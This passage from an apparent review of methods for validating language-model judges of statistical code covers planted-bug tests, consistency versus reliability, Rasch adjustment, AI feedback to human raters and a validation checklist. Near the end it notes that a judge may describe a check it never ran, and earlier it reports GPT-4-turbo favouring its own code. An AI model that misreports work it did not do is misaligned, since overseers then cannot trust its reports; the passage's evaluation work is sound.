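The researchers also made two versions of each of 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly passed. One version contained a planted bug, and the other behaved exactly like the original but had, for example, a renamed variable or a different kind of loop. Both models caught at least 88% of the bugs, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python.

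Planted errors can therefore make a judge look better than it is. In the main experiment, GPT-4-turbo caught only 50% of the wrong Java functions and 65% of the wrong Python functions. The planted bugs were probably easier to find, partly because they were put in functions that both models had already judged correctly. The rejected rewrites show that some of the models' apparent skill at catching bugs was just a tendency to reject code. Some reversals were likely anyway, because the researchers had selected functions that the models passed the first time.

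GPT-4-turbo's ratings also varied with who wrote the code. It passed 41 percentage points more of its own Java functions than the tests did, compared with 19 to 35 points more for the other models' functions. The researchers found that this bias towards its own code was statistically significant but very small. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed the tests, but only 28% of all correct Java functions. This gap might reflect a bias against human code or a difference in task difficulty, since the human-written functions covered every task, while the correct AI-written ones probably came mostly from easier tasks.

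### Judges that agree with themselves

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested whether a model judge that gives the same score on repeated runs is also reliable. The study used 300 answers to general questions, written by GPT-2, a small and very old language model. Nine people and two small model judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the model judges did so three times.

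| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount by which the judge scored higher | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Human disagreement can't explain these low correlations. The human raters' average score had a reliability of 0.996, which would have allowed a correlation of almost 1. The answers were text, not code, and both judges were weak by current standards, but any judge can be consistent and still wrong. Repeating a prompt shows only how much the score varies by chance. If a judge always overlooks the SAS default, it will give Program B the same wrong score every time, and repetition won't reveal the error.

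Averaging repeated scores from one judge helps less than averaging scores from independent raters, because it reduces random variation between runs but leaves the judge's consistent mistakes in place. Repeated scores are also uninformative in some set-ups. Zhou and colleagues set their model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so most repeated scores would have matched whether they were right or wrong.

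Many-facet Rasch models, which adjust scores for each rater's severity, can include model judges as well as people. Each combination of model and prompt counts as a separate rater, since a new prompt can make the same model stricter. The adjustment would help with Llama's excess of 23 points but not with its low correlation, because adjusting for severity doesn't change how Llama orders the answers.

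Adding several model judges to a Rasch analysis can hide an error. Suppose three model judges give a program a 5 for correctness and one statistician gives it a 1. The analysis would estimate the program's quality mostly from the three high scores, and might flag the statistician as the rater who doesn't fit. Researchers should first estimate quality from the human scores or a verified answer, then measure how far each model judge's scores differ from that estimate.

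### AI feedback for human raters

Instead of replacing human raters, a language model can give them feedback. A study presented at a workshop of ICSE 2026, a major software engineering conference, found that AI feedback raised the internal consistency of ratings by up to 0.19. Internal consistency is how closely the scores on different items rise and fall together, and the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a form with *k* items,

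alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

This is the same alpha that measures the reliability of several raters' average score, with items in place of raters. For alpha to rise by 0.19, from 0.68 to 0.87, on a form with five items of equal variance, the average correlation between items must rise from about 0.30 to 0.57. This might happen because raters understand the items better, or because they form one impression from the AI's feedback and apply it to every item.

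In this invented example, a statistician scores the four chemical-leak programs for correctness and readability. The statistician then receives incorrect AI feedback that Program B is correct.

| Program | Readability | Correctness before feedback | Correctness after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B (reversed odds ratio) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Cronbach's alpha** | | **0.40** | **1.00** |

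Alpha rises from 0.40 to 1.00 because the statistician gives up a correct judgement. The low value before the feedback was not a fault, since a readable program can give a wrong result. Alpha suits a set of items meant to measure one quality, but correctness and readability are separate qualities. It doesn't measure whether a rater is right or whether two raters agree about a program.

To find out why consistency improved, researchers could record each rater's scores before and after the feedback, and give some raters feedback from a different model. If raters who saw the same feedback agree much more with each other than with raters who saw different feedback, the shared text is probably causing the agreement. If their judgement has improved, they should catch more silent errors without raising more false alarms. Researchers should also include some deliberately wrong feedback to measure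 how often raters accept it.

### How to validate a judge

A validation study should test whether a judge finds errors, as well as whether it agrees with people:

1. **Fix the human scores and the answer key first.** Raters should score independently, without seeing the judge's output. Someone should also verify each program's result, so that a mistake shared by all the raters doesn't become the standard.
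2. **Separate development from testing.** Researchers can adjust the prompt on one set of tasks, but should test it on others. All the programs for a task belong in the same set.
3. **Match the materials.** The judge should get the same task, code, log and output as the people it is compared with. It should also quote the evidence for its verdict, such as the log line that names the modelled outcome.
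4. **Report silently wrong programs separately.** The report should give the judge's sensitivity for these programs and its false-alarm rate for correct ones.
5. **Use judges from different model families.** At least one should come from a different family than the model that wrote the program, which makes a shared blind spot less likely but doesn't rule it out.
6. **Add known faults and harmless rewrites.** Researchers can plant the faults as they would for human raters, and use the rewrites to measure false alarms.
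7. **Repeat the test when the model or prompt changes.** A result for one version may not hold for the next.

The answer key needs checking too. Crupi and colleagues started with 460 programming problems and dropped 86. In 59 of these, the reference solution failed its own tests, and in the other 27, an empty or trivial function passed.

The need for separate results is clear from another invented example, in which a judge recognises every crash but no silent errors:

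| Type of program | Number | Correct verdicts by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 40 | 40 |
| Ran, right result | 50 | 50 |
| Ran, silent error | 10 | 0 |
| **All programs** | **100** | **90** |

The judge is right about 90 of the 100 programs, and its kappa with the answer key is 0.80. But 40 of those correct verdicts are for programs that crashed, which could have been found by running them. The judge passes all 60 programs that ran, including the 10 that gave wrong results, so its sensitivity among them is 0% and its kappa is 0.

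### When the judge can run code

The judges in these studies only read what they were given. Even when SWE-Judge writes tests, it predicts their results instead of running them. To catch the reversed odds ratio without running the code, a model has to apply the SAS default correctly.

A judge with access to SAS and the data can calculate the correct odds ratio of 2.0 and compare it with the 0.5 that Program B prints when run. The judge can also choose and write other checks for each program, such as recoding the outcome or counting the rows after a join.

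A judge that can run code is also easier to validate. If it reports that a program dropped 184 eyes from the data, it can supply the code that counts them. A statistician can run that code and inspect the missing rows, so the finding doesn't depend on how many raters noticed the problem. Researchers should save the judge's code and results along with its score, because a judge may describe a check that it never ran.

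A language model that checks a result by writing its own program can still misread the question. Its program may then repeat an error in the one it is rating and appear to confirm a wrong result. The model should therefore work from an analysis plan that a person has approved, and calculate its answer before it sees the program it is rating.
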